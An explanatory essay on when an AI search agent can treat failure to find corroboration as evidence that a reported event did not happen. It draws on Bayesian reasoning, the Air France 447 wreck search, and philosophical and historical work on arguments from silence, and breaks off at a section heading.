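# Missing corroboration as evidence: when an AI agent should conclude that a reported event did not happen

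## What does it mean to treat missing confirmation as evidence?

People and AI systems often learn of an event from a single report, look for confirmation and find none. How much this counts against the report depends on what the search could have found. Suppose an AI agent, here a language model that can use tools such as a search engine, receives a message that a road bridge in a large city collapsed two hours ago. The agent searches the news and finds nothing. Later the same day, it receives a message that thirty people are protesting outside a council office in a remote town, and a news search finds nothing about that either.

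Both searches found nothing, but they should change the agent's estimate by very different amounts. A bridge collapse in a large city stops traffic, brings out the emergency services and is seen by many people with phones. Within two hours the local papers, the broadcasters or the transport authority would almost certainly have published something, and an ordinary search would probably find some of it. An empty result is therefore much more likely if the bridge did not fall than if it did. In the protest case, the town may have no reporter, and the only trace of the event may be a few photographs in a private chat group. The agent should expect an empty result whether or not anyone protested, so the result gives it almost no reason to doubt the message.

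Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, give an everyday example of this inference, in which someone looks for keys on a bookshelf, sees only books and concludes that the keys are not there. Their other example is Vulcan, a planet that would have explained disturbances in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers kept looking, found nothing and concluded that Vulcan did not exist. Brown and Key argue that finding nothing is informative when the method of looking is sound and the searcher could reasonably expect to find evidence if the hypothesis were true. They accept the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" as a caution but reject it as a general rule. The caution is appropriate in the protest example, but following it in the bridge example would lead the agent to discard useful information.

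Fact-checkers reason this way about real claims. On 22 December 2025, a post on X claimed that a cruise ship had hit a bridge in Norway a day after the bridge opened and that hundreds of cars had fallen. For *Video Does NOT Show Real Ship Colliding With Bridge In Norway*, Malashenko (2025) searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no such story. She counted that against the claim because news media would have covered a disaster of that size heavily. She also noted that in the post's video, the bridge rippled like rubber when it should have broken, and a truck trailer moved along the road with no tractor pulling it.

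### The basic terms

A report is any claim that an event happened, whether it reaches the agent as a message, a post, an article or a remark by a user. Corroboration is confirmation of the report by a source that does not depend on the original one. If a resident reports seeing a bridge fall, a shopkeeper who also saw it fall is a second source. But if the shopkeeper only heard about it from the resident, the agent still has one source, even after forty strangers repost the resident's message and a news site publishes an article that cites nothing else.

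Philosophers draw a related line. *Corroborative Evidence*, a paper on how one piece of evidence strengthens another, separates reasons that support a premise of an argument from further independent reasons that bear directly on its conclusion. Learning that the sender is an honest person who lives by the river supports a premise. A police notice closing the road is a further reason to believe the conclusion, and only something of this second sort is corroboration in the sense used here. (The paper itself keeps the word for a narrower effect, in which new evidence lends credibility to the old.)

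The lack of a denial does not corroborate a report unless someone would normally have denied a false one. Brown and Key recall that Senator Joseph McCarthy reportedly justified naming someone as a communist by saying that nothing in the files disproved it.

Silence is the result of a search that found no corroboration. It is specific to the words used, the sources searched, and the time of the search. The statement "There is silence about the bridge" is therefore incomplete until it is clear who looked and where.

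How strongly a failed search counts against a report depends on two probabilities. The detection probability is the chance that this searcher, with these tools and at this time, would find corroboration if the report were true. It depends on the searcher as well as the event. For the same bridge collapse, it may be high for an agent that reads live local news in the local language, and low for one that searched four minutes after the collapse or can read only English-language papers. The false confirmation rate is the chance that the same search would find apparent corroboration if the report were false. A search for the bridge might return an undated article about an old collapse, a report on another bridge with a similar name, or an article that repeats the hoax.

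Downey's *Absence of Evidence* uses the Bayesian definition of evidence, in which an observation is evidence against a hypothesis if it would be less likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. Failure to confirm a reported bridge collapse counts against the report because a search is less likely to find no confirmation if the bridge fell than if it stands. That difference shrinks when the detection probability, the chance that a search would confirm a real collapse, is low. It also shrinks when the false confirmation rate, the chance that a search would appear to confirm a false report, is high. If false rumours of this kind usually produce something that looks like confirmation, finding none is less typical of a false rumour, and the agent should treat it as weaker evidence.

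The prior is the probability the agent gives the report before accounting for the search result, and the posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. The prior reflects both the message and its sender. It is low for a text from an unknown number and high for one from the engineer in charge of the bridge, whose report may still be more likely true than false after a search finds nothing. Odds compare the chance that the report is true with the chance that it is false, so a one-in-five chance becomes odds of one to four. Evidence changes odds by multiplication, so they can be used to calculate how far silence should lower the probability of the collapse.

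To answer the person who asked, the agent has to choose a verdict as well as estimate a probability. There are three verdicts: the report is true, false, or unconfirmed. "Unconfirmed" means that nothing has corroborated the report and nothing has shown it to be false. It describes the state of the evidence and does not mean a fifty-fifty chance. The agent could call both the bridge and the protest unconfirmed while thinking the first very unlikely and the second quite probable.

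The verdict also doesn't oblige anyone to wait. In early December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a fake picture, probably made with AI, spread on social media. It appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, described the response in a parliamentary answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). Network Rail, which runs the tracks, treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a telephone call from a member of the public. Its protocols for such reports include stopping trains and sending staff to inspect. At the same time, it checks drivers' reports, CCTV and structural monitoring systems. A camera that shows the bridge standing is direct evidence against the report, and stronger evidence than a lack of confirmation.

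### How an agent searches

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, and its training data stop at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Whether or not a bridge fell two hours ago, the model would have no memory of a collapse, so memory's detection probability for this event is zero. A model that goes from "I know of no such collapse" to "there was no such collapse" is therefore drawing a conclusion without evidence, and chatbots can deny real events this way. Memory is also uneven before the cutoff. A model may know a year's national elections well but hardly anything about a small town in the same year.

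Developers deal with this by connecting the model to outside sources. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model queries an external body of knowledge and bases its response on the evidence it retrieves. Later systems can use search engines, web browsers and other tools over several steps. A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that searches documents or the web and answers from what it finds.

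*Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on retrieval for such agents, describes the cycle. The agent reasons in writing about what information is still missing, then writes a query. A retriever returns a set of passages, which are added to the text the agent is working from. The cycle repeats until the agent judges that it has enough information and writes its answer. *RAVine* (2025), a method for evaluating search agents, gives them only two tools. "Search" takes a query and returns the most relevant pages, and "fetch" takes a web address and returns that page's content. For the bridge, an agent might search for the bridge's name with the word "collapse", read the results, fetch the home page of the city's main newspaper, and stop.

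One hasty query has a lower detection probability than five careful ones, so it matters when the agent stops searching. The amount of text that reaches the model also matters. In the main set-up of *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, the search tool returns five results and passes on only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each document, which is less than a page of ordinary print. A sentence confirming the collapse would not reach the model if it were in the sixth result or near the end of a long article.

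Commercial search tools also have limits. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for web search in its Claude models, lists settings that let a developer cap the number of searches, allow or exclude particular websites, and adapt results to a user's location. In newer versions, Claude can also write code that filters the results before it reads them. All of these can change the detection probability. For example, an agent that can search only its owner's help pages will find nothing about the bridge, whatever has happened to it. The person asking about the bridge may not know about any of these limits.

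Even when no source confirms a reported bridge collapse, a search tool that returns the closest matches will usually return something, such as last spring's inspection of the same bridge or a collapse in another country. The model has to read these excerpts and judge that none of them confirms the report. Otherwise, it may mistake the foreign collapse for the local one and report corroboration that does not exist.

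### Three meanings of "nothing found"

An agent can write "There are no reports of a bridge collapse" in three different situations, and the reader cannot tell which one applies.

**No search was made.** The model answered from memory because it had no search tool or did not use the one it had. Claude decides when to use Anthropic's search tool, though developers can steer it towards searching more or less readily. A failed search also belongs here, since it examined nothing. Anthropic's system returns an empty list when a search finds no matches, and an error code when a search fails, for instance because the agent has used up its allowance. But the error arrives inside a response whose overall status is "success", so software that checks only the status could report a failed search as an empty one. The agent would then treat the lack of results as evidence about the bridge, even though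 nothing was searched.

**A search found nothing.** This is silence in the strict sense, and as evidence against the event it can range from almost worthless, as in the protest example, to very strong, as in the bridge example.

An agent can conclude that an event did not happen if a complete record has no entry for it. A complete record lists every item within a stated scope. For example, if a city keeps a live register of every closed road, a collapsed bridge would have to be on it. If the bridge is not listed, the agent can answer that it has not collapsed.

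An agent should check a record's scope as carefully as its completeness. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of whether any paper at an academic conference, in any track, had a title containing a certain phrase. The agent sees a list of titles, none of which contains it. If the list is the top twenty results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown". If it is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it is the official index of the main track only, the answer is "unknown" again, because the list is complete only for that track and the user asked about every track. Similarly, if the city updates the road register at midnight, the register may be complete for yesterday but omit the last two hours.

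Database researchers distinguish between a closed-world assumption, under which a missing fact counts as false, and an open-world assumption, under which it stays unknown. The open-world assumption fits news searches, since nobody publishes a full list of the day's events. By Min and colleagues' standard, then, even the striking lack of reports about the bridge does not justify a certified "no". Probability theory still allows the agent to consider the collapse very unlikely. The two positions are compatible, because one concerns what a record establishes and the other how strongly to believe something, but an agent that has to give a single answer has reason to say "unknown" and reason to say "no".

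### Two opposite errors

Min and colleagues name two errors. Over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence is too incomplete to justify it, and under-closure is answering "unknown" when a complete record justifies "no". An agent can't avoid both by always giving the same answer. If it always answers "unknown", it never commits over-closure but fails every question that a complete record has settled, and if it always answers "no", it commits over-closure whenever the evidence is too incomplete.

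Over-closure mostly harms people affected by an event that did happen. A driver who trusts the agent's "no" may set out for a bridge that is no longer there. The agent dismisses the account of the protesters in the remote town because of a search that could not have found them, and this will happen more often in places with little press coverage than in large cities. The harm is graver in medicine. If an agent checks an extract from a list of contraindications (conditions that make a drug unsafe), does not find the patient's condition and answers that the drug is safe, the patient bears the risk that the extract left that condition out.

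Under-closure, where an agent leaves a question open that the evidence already settles, harms the people waiting for an answer. For example, an agent may tell a grant applicant that their eligibility is unknown even though they are not on the complete list of exclusions. A false rumour also lasts longer when an agent could reject it but keeps calling it unconfirmed.

The Lancaster picture gives some idea of the disruption such waiting can cause. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), Network Rail stopped services across the bridge for about an hour and a half, which delayed thirty-two passenger and freight trains. The doubt was justified because nobody had yet inspected the bridge. Any further delay would have been under-closure if the company had kept the line shut after its inspectors found the whole structure sound.

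## How much should silence lower the probability of a report?

An agent that has looked for news of a reported bridge collapse and found none can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, to calculate how far to lower its probability that the bridge fell. The calculation requires the prior, the detection probability (d) and the false confirmation rate (f).

### The likelihood ratio of silence

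If the bridge fell, the search finds corroboration with probability d and finds nothing with probability 1 − d. If the bridge still stands, the search turns up apparent corroboration with probability f and finds nothing with probability 1 − f. Writing p for the prior, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a collapse after silence:

posterior = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The bottom line adds up the two ways in which silence can come about. The posterior probability that the bridge stands has the same bottom line, with (1 − p)(1 − f) on top. Dividing one posterior by the other cancels the bottom line and leaves a simpler rule in terms of odds:

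posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

The fraction (1 − d) / (1 − f) is the likelihood ratio of silence. If d is larger than f, the ratio is below one and silence counts against the report. If d equals f, silence doesn't change the report's probability. If d and f are both close to zero, the ratio is close to one, and the agent should roughly keep its original estimate.

In the rare case that d is smaller than f, silence makes the report more likely to be true. Suppose a government suppresses all news of real accidents at an army depot, while hoaxers who invent accidents there also build fake news pages to support them. An apparent news story about an accident would then point to a hoax, and finding no story would slightly favour the report.

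For a good search, the result depends mostly on the chance of a miss, 1 − d. Downey, for example, estimates a 99% chance that people would have found unicorns by now if they existed, and assumes no false discoveries, so the failure to find any is evidence of 100 to 1 against them. With a 95% chance, it would be only 20 to 1. A change of a few points matters much less when d is low. Raising d from 10% to 14% moves the ratio only from about 0.9 to 0.86. Small errors in f also matter little. With d at 95%, raising f from 2% to 10% moves the ratio from 0.051 to 0.056.

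### The bridge in numbers

Suppose the agent's prior for a collapse is 30%, or odds of three to seven (about 0.43), and f is 2%. The prior already accounts for the message and its sender.

If the agent can search live local news and d is 95%, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.98, or about 0.051. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.051 gives odds of about 0.022, which is a probability of about 2%. If the agent can read only foreign newspapers and d is 20%, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82, and the probability falls only to about 26%. The agent could truthfully write "I found no reports of a collapse" in either case, but only the local news search nearly rules out a collapse.

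| Detection probability (d) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of a collapse after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.97 | 29% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 26% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 18% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 8% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 2% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.4% |

The prior matters as much as the search. If the message came from the engineer in charge of the bridge and the agent gave the report a 98% probability of being true, the odds would start at 49 to 1. With d at 95%, the same silence would cut them to about 2.5 to 1, so the probability of a collapse would still be 71%.

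In practice the agent has to estimate d, partly from data on how often the press covers events of that kind. If it can only narrow d to between 50% and 95%, it should report that the probability of a collapse is between 2% and 18%, because a single figure would hide the uncertainty about d, which is the largest source of doubt.

### A search that can lower belief can also raise it

Before it searches, the agent can calculate how each result would change its estimate. With d at 95%, the chance of finding corroboration is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.02, or about 30%, and finding it would raise the probability of a collapse from 30% to 95%. The chance of silence is about 70%, and silence would lower the probability to 2%. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by the chance of each result, equals the 30% prior.

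This holds for any search. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the principle its name and derives it in three lines. Let H be the claim that the report is true and E the discovery of corroboration. Either the search finds corroboration or it does not, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The prior is therefore a weighted average of the two possible posteriors and has to lie between them. If silence would lower the agent's estimate, corroboration would have to raise it.

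The two possible changes also balance when each is weighted by its probability. With d at 20%, the agent has only a 7% chance of finding corroboration, which would raise the estimate by 51 points to 81%. It has a 93% chance of finding none, which would lower the estimate by only four points because the agent already expected silence.

In 1942, Earl Warren, a leading California politician, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was an ominous sign that a hidden network was waiting to attack. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* grants that such a network might delay its attacks, but points out that a lack of sabotage is still more likely if there is no network. To be consistent, Warren would have had to treat an act of sabotage as evidence that no network existed. Likewise, people who take a lack of news coverage as proof that an event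 was covered up would have to treat a front-page story about it as a reason to doubt that it happened.

An agent can use the principle to check its own reasoning. Suppose it decides in advance to dismiss any social media post about the bridge as a copy of the original rumour. No post could then raise its estimate of the probability of a collapse, so a lack of posts should not lower it either. If the agent later cites the lack of posts as a reason for doubt, it is counting evidence it had already decided to ignore.

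### Stephens's proof and the limits of the slogan

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the same mathematics to test the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". He makes the slogan testable by taking "absence of evidence" to mean that someone looked for evidence and did not find it, and "evidence of absence" to mean an observation that lowers the probability that the thing exists.

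His proof needs three assumptions. First, the searcher must not already be certain that the hypothesis is true, since no evidence can change a probability of one. (A probability of zero must also be excluded, because nothing can lower it.) Second, the searcher must be more likely to find the evidence if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Third, the searcher must take into account everything else relevant that they know.

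E is evidence for a hypothesis H if P(E | H) is greater than P(E | not H), or, in the terms used for the bridge, if d is greater than f. Subtracting both sides from one reverses the inequality, so failing to find E is more likely if H is false than if H is true. By the Bayesian account of evidence, that failure supports H being false. This holds for any prior other than 0 or 1.

The third assumption matters more than it first seems to. Stephens imagines looking for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. Normally a lack of tracks is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up any tracks, smooth snow is equally likely with or without a bear, so it isn't evidence either way. Someone who forgot about the friend would apply the rule correctly and still get the wrong answer. An agent would make the same mistake if it forgot that its owner had blocked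 every news site in the region.

Stephens notes that the proof gives the direction of the change but not its size, and that other evidence may outweigh the silence. He also accepts the slogan as a point of logic, since a claim is not false just because nobody has proved it true.

The slogan is also right if nobody searched. Stephens's example is a drug that no one has checked for harmful side effects. The lack of evidence for such effects is not evidence that the drug is safe, because the chance of finding any was about zero whether or not the drug is harmful. The same is true of a language model that has no search tool and no information about yesterday's bridge collapse.

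The slogan is nearly right for a weak search, which falls between no search and a thorough one. Stephens suspects that part of its appeal comes from statistics, where a trial may find no significant difference between a drug and a placebo because the trial was poorly designed. A trial's power, or its chance of detecting a real effect, corresponds closely to d in a news search, and its significance level, or its chance of a false alarm, corresponds to f. A null result from a trial with 20% power and a 5% significance level multiplies the odds of a real effect by 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. That is evidence against the drug, but so weak that a doctor would lose almost nothing by ignoring it.

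### When every search fails for the same reason

The 2% figure for the bridge depends on the search tool working. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tool cannot find this sort of news, perhaps because its index leaves out the city's newspapers. It would then find nothing whether or not the bridge fell. If the bridge fell, the chance of silence is now 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%. If it stands, the chance is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.98, or 98.2%. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.051 to about 0.148, and the probability of a collapse after silence nearly triples, to about 6%.

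If searches missed real events independently of one another, searching again would greatly reduce the agent's doubt. Three searches that each had a 5% chance of missing a real collapse would all miss it about once in 8,000 times, and three empty searches would lower the probability of a collapse to roughly one in 18,000.

But a blind tool is blind on every search, so repeating the search shrinks only the 0.90 × 0.05 term and leaves the 0.10 unchanged. However many times the agent searches, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.10 / 0.982, and the probability of a collapse cannot fall below about 4%. This assumes that repeated searches return the same misleading pages, if there are any, and so add no new false confirmations. Two searches already bring the probability close to 4%, so an agent learns hardly more from twenty fruitless searches than from two.

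Checking a different tool helps more. If a second tool has the same strengths and an independent 10% chance of being blind, silence from both lowers the probability to just under 1%. The gain depends on the tools failing for different reasons. Two search engines that use the same news index effectively count as one tool, and if no reporter has reached the bridge yet, every news search will fail.

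The agent can also test its search tool by looking for a story it knows the city's main newspaper covered that morning, such as a minor road accident. If it finds the article, the tool is less likely to be missing local coverage, so the silence about the bridge is stronger evidence against the report. If it doesn't, the silence is nearly worthless as evidence.

Silence should also change what the agent believes about the tool. If the bridge did fall and one search missed it, the probability that the tool was blind is 0.10 / 0.145, or 69%. An agent that later sees a genuine photograph of the wreckage should therefore stop trusting that tool for local news, including its earlier results.

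### How the detection probability grows with time

Four minutes after a collapse, even a good search will probably find nothing, because nobody has published anything yet. The detection probability rises as reporters publish and search engines index their reports. Suppose the detection probability for the bridge collapse is 5% after four minutes, 50% after half an hour and 95% after two hours. If the prior probability of a collapse is 30%, finding no reports at those times would lower it to 29%, 18% and 2%, respectively.

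Some older measurements of the delays come from *Reuters Tracer* (2017), a paper on a system that Reuters built to detect news on Twitter. The paper compares the system's first tweet about an event with the first story from six global news organisations. The system was 27 minutes ahead when the event was unexpected, and 53 minutes ahead when the news came from local sources such as fire and police departments, local government or local media. An agent that searched only the big international outlets could therefore have found nothing for about an hour after a local emergency, even if local sources had already confirmed it.

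News of major events spreads faster than other news. Researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Glasgow compared Twitter with newswires over 77 days in the summer of 2011, according to a summary by WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers. Of 27 major events, 15 appeared first on the newswires, eight appeared first on Twitter and four were ties. Most of the gaps ranged from a few seconds to several minutes. For the many other stories that appeared first on Twitter, the median delay before a newswire report was 53 minutes. Search tools and social media have changed a lot since then, so these figures are only a rough guide to current delays.

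Such delays also apply only to stories that the outlets eventually ran. Many real events never get a story, however long the agent waits. The detection probability d therefore rises towards a ceiling, which is the chance that the event ever leaves a trace this tool can find. That ceiling may be 95% or more for the bridge but 20% for the protest in the remote town, where waiting a month would tell the agent no more than waiting a day. Over longer periods, d can even fall as people delete posts and websites close.

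An agent that searches repeatedly should not count the same silence twice. Suppose it finds nothing after half an hour and lowers its estimate from 30% to 18%, then finds nothing after two hours. If it now applies the two-hour ratio to the 18%, it gets about 1%, which is too low. Articles rarely disappear within two hours, so the later search covers everything the earlier one could have found. The agent should go back to the 30% and apply the two-hour ratio once, which gives 2%.

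### The search for Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Investigators worked out that it must have gone down within 40 nautical miles (74 kilometres) of its last reported position. Each of its two flight recorders carried a beacon designed to give off sound pulses underwater for about forty days. Ships towed sensitive underwater microphones through the area for a month without detecting either beacon. Sonar searches elsewhere in August 2009 and in the spring of 2010 also failed to find the wreckage.

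According to BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), the official account by the French air accident bureau, one of the microphones came within about 2,000 metres of one of the wreck's beacons on 23 June 2009, close enough in theory for an operator to hear it. When the bureau rated how well the ships had covered each square of the map, it assumed that the beacons worked, so it treated the silence as strong evidence against the square where the wreck lay.

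In July 2010 the bureau asked a team of analysts to combine all the evidence. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they did it. They represented the possible locations by 75,000 points, each with a weight equal to its probability. After an unsuccessful search, they changed the weight w of each point n by this formula:

new w(n) = [1 − p(n)] × w(n) / sum of [1 − p] × w over all points

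Here p(n), the detection probability, is the chance that the search would have found the wreck if it lay at point n. The top line lowers the weight of well-searched points, and the bottom line rescales the weights so they still add up to one. Suppose, to take simpler numbers than theirs, that half the probability lies inside a searched strip. If p there is 0.9, silence cuts the strip's share from 50% to 9% and raises the share of the rest of the map to 91%. If p is zero, the strip's share stays at 50%.

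The analysts therefore had to estimate p for the beacon search. They put the chance that the microphones would detect a working beacon within range at 0.9 or more, and the chance that a single beacon survived the crash at 0.8. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they shared the same fate, perhaps because they sat close together, the second beacon added nothing and the chance was 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Stone and colleagues averaged the two figures, counting the shared-fate one three times as much, and used 0.77. Silence therefore multiplied the weight of each searched point by 1 − 0.77, or 0.23.

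The analysts treated the surface search the same way. Aircraft and ships had found no debris for almost six days, which seemed unlikely if the search had worked as the model assumed, so the analysts gave a 0.7 chance that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason. If q is the chance that an effective search would miss debris from a given point, the overall chance of a miss was 0.7 + 0.3q, which is at least 0.7 however small q is. The calculation is the same as for the blind search tool, but with a much higher chance that the search was ineffective.

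Even 0.77 now looks too high for the beacons. Stone's *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (2011), written for the operations research society INFORMS, reports that data from past crashes made it look very unlikely that both beacons had failed, and that tests at sea showed the listening equipment working properly. Those tests could check only the receivers. Testing a news search can leave the same gap, because finding a report of this morning's road accident shows that the tool works but not that anyone has written about the bridge.

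The analysts' doubts led them to draw a second map, which assumed that both beacons had failed. It gave a high probability to an area near the centre of the circle that the microphones had already covered. The next search began in the centre and found the wreck after about a week, in early April 2011, some 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observes that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the covered area as cleared. He credits the analysts' judgement more than Bayes' theorem, which accounts only for the uncertainties people choose to include.

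The beacons were probably dead, but this is not certain. A remotely operated underwater vehicle recovered only one, and it gave no signal when investigators connected it to a charged battery. Stone and colleagues conclude that the crash had damaged both beacons. The BEA calls the examination inconclusive because it took place more than two years after the crash and could not show what state the beacons were in immediately afterward.

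The search also produced a false confirmation. In May 2010 the French navy announced that recordings from one of its submarines contained sounds like those of a beacon. The bureau broke off its planned search, spent several days searching the area where the sounds had been recorded, and found nothing. Further analysis cast doubt on the detections, and the wreck was later found 40 nautical miles from that area.

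Stone and colleagues later thought that they should have drawn one map that tracked both the wreck's location and the state of the beacons. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, explains that the failed search would then have updated both. Their figures suggest that if the wreck lay within range and the beacons either all worked or all failed, the chance of silence was 28%, with a 20% chance that the beacons had failed and an 8% chance that they worked but the microphones missed them. Failed beacons would therefore have accounted for about 71% of the chance of silence from a wreck within range. That was a reason to use sonar, which needs no beacon, to search water that the ships had already covered.

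## What must be true before an argument from silence is sound?

The beacon search for flight 447 misled the searchers because they assumed the beacons were working, which was probably false. Every conclusion from silence rests on assumptions like this, and philosophers, historians and computer scientists have tried to spell them out.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, studies the thought "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". In a column for the Illinois Times, he accepts that the Eiffel Tower probably hasn't collapsed if he hasn't heard that it has. But he also describes a friend who used the same reasoning to deny that extreme poverty had fallen sharply worldwide over two decades. Poverty had fallen, but news outlets had reported little about it.

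Goldberg's 2010 book *Relying on Others* sets five conditions for trusting the thought "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now." Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) explain in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* that he considers a belief that meets all five reliable enough to count as knowledge if it is true.

Two of the conditions concern the sources. Someone in the community must routinely report events of this kind, and they must be good at discovering them and making them public. A large city has reporters and a transport authority that do this for collapsed bridges. The same reporters might never learn of a hairline crack inside a bridge cable, so their silence is weak evidence that there isn't one.

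The sources must also have had enough time to report the event. For a collapse in a large city, two hours is probably enough, but four minutes is not.

The other two conditions concern the hearer, which here is the agent. First, the agent must be able to find a report if someone publishes one. An agent that can read only foreign newspapers can't find a report in the local press, however thorough the local coverage is. Second, the agent must not have come across a report. An agent that skims past a confirming sentence in its fifth search result doesn't meet this condition, because it has come across a report without noticing.

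Axel Gelfert, another philosopher, adds that news must spread beyond whoever first picks it up. A field reporter may send a story to a global agency, which passes it to a national one, and the story can stop at any step. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree, though they think their own version of Goldberg's conditions already implies this.

Pedersen and Kallestrup also defend a stronger claim about sources that nearly always supply evidence of events that happened and hardly ever of events that didn't. If such a source hasn't supplied enough evidence to justify believing that an event happened, that lack of evidence justifies believing that it did not happen. Both conditions matter. As an example of a report of something that hadn't happened, they mention that Der Spiegel published an obituary of the first President Bush in December 2012, when he was still alive.

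Hundleby (2021) observes in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure* that this way of reasoning lets people dismiss a surprising claim with very little discussion. They may be wrong to dismiss it if their news coverage is poorer than they think. Goldberg's column gives the example of a devoted Fox News viewer who rejects reliable reports about climate change because Fox hasn't carried them. He adds that many people still expect the local coverage they had before many local outlets closed. A language model could make the same mistake if it learned what a city's newspapers cover from articles written before half of those newspapers shut down.

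Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, extends Goldberg's idea from events to expert opinion. Hrishikesh Joshi had argued that lay people can trust experts only if they see the experts answer objections, including bad ones, because lay people can't tell which objections are bad. Levy replies that someone who can't judge an objection can't judge the answer to it either, so if Joshi were right, lay people could never trust experts. Levy suggests that they can instead rely on the thought that experts would have dealt with any good objection by now.

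Suppose a user sends the agent a video arguing that a common type of suspension bridge is unsafe. To dismiss it on Levy's grounds, the agent needs good reason to believe three things:

- if the objection were worth addressing, engineers would have addressed it;
- if it were good enough to change their minds, it would have changed them;
- if they had changed their minds, the agent would have heard.

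Engineers' track record supports the first two conditions. The last depends on how much the public cares. Levy's own example is a video claiming that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by between 2.45 and 3.98 degrees, when the accepted range is 2.5 to 4. A lack of news coverage would be no reason to dismiss that claim, because such a small revision would never make the news. Neither would a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. But a finding that a common type of bridge was about to fail would be reported, so a lack of coverage would be a reason to doubt it.

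Levy accepts that coverage depends on facts about the experts and the media, and that people can be wrong about those facts without any inner sign of it. Someone who dismisses a good objection to bad science may reason exactly like someone who dismisses a bad objection to good science. An agent therefore has to check its sources to establish that it has coverage, because examining its own reasoning isn't enough.

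### What historians require

Historians can infer from a document's silence that an event did not happen only if the writer would certainly have known about the event and would certainly have mentioned it, according to Gilbert Garraghan's guide to historical method (excerpted in Scriptural Mormonism's *Gilbert J. Garraghan on the Argument from Silence*, 2024). Otherwise the silence may come from ignorance, forgetfulness or deliberate omission.

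John Lange set stricter conditions in 1966, which *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) summarises. A surviving document must leave the event out, its author must have intended to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. A road authority's register of closures can meet these conditions, but a newspaper doesn't, because its editors choose what to print. Lange considered an argument that didn't meet them suggestive but not conclusive.

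Timothy McGrew replaced "certainly" with probabilities in 2014. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (Milstead, 2018) describes McGrew's method, which multiplies three probabilities: that the author noticed the event if it happened, that they recorded it if they noticed it, and that the record survived and is known to today's historians if they recorded it. The product approximates the detection probability, though it is strictly a minimum because evidence might also arrive by another route.

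The same method works for news. Suppose there is a 99% chance that someone notices a collapsed bridge, a 98% chance that a local outlet then publishes the story and a 98% chance that the agent's search finds it. Multiplying these gives a 95% chance that the agent finds a report of a real collapse. For the protest in the remote town, the figures might be 90%, 30% and 60%, which multiply to 16%.

McGrew's examples show how quickly an argument from silence weakens. The argument depends on three probabilities: that, if the event happened, the author would have noticed it, would have written it down, and would have left a record that survived. Suppose a historian starts out thinking the event equally likely to have happened or not. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, which many people would call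 "probable", silence raises it to less than 60%. A historian can therefore think each step probable and still have almost no argument. McGrew concludes that an argument from silence has to meet a demanding standard before it carries more than very slight weight.

Isaac Taylor, a nineteenth-century writer whom Historical Apologetics' *The argument from silence* quotes, offers some support for this caution. He points out that no ancient writer mentions certain important facts that inscriptions, coins or buildings put beyond doubt, which shows that historians have sometimes left out events they must have known about. Taylor doesn't count how often this happened, and the site quoting him defends Christianity, which critics have often attacked with arguments from silence.

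Second-hand silence is even weaker evidence. The Victorian critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's books are lost, so Cassels relied on Eusebius, a later church historian who quotes Papias but never reports that he mentioned those two Gospels. Milstead shows that this argument needs six probabilities, three for Papias and three for Eusebius. If we started with a 50% estimate that Papias did not know the Gospels, the silence would raise it to about 79% if each probability were 0.95, but only to about 51% if each were 0.6. An agent reasons like Cassels if it searches a national news site, finds no mention of a local report and concludes that the local paper reported nothing.

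Duncan objects that nobody can put numbers on such judgements, so an argument from silence depends on how far its audience trusts the expert who makes it. Milstead's answer is to try the highest and lowest figures a reasonable person would accept and check whether the conclusion holds for both. An agent judging recent news has an advantage over both writers, because it can look up how often the press reports events of a given kind.

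### How convincing do people find negative evidence?

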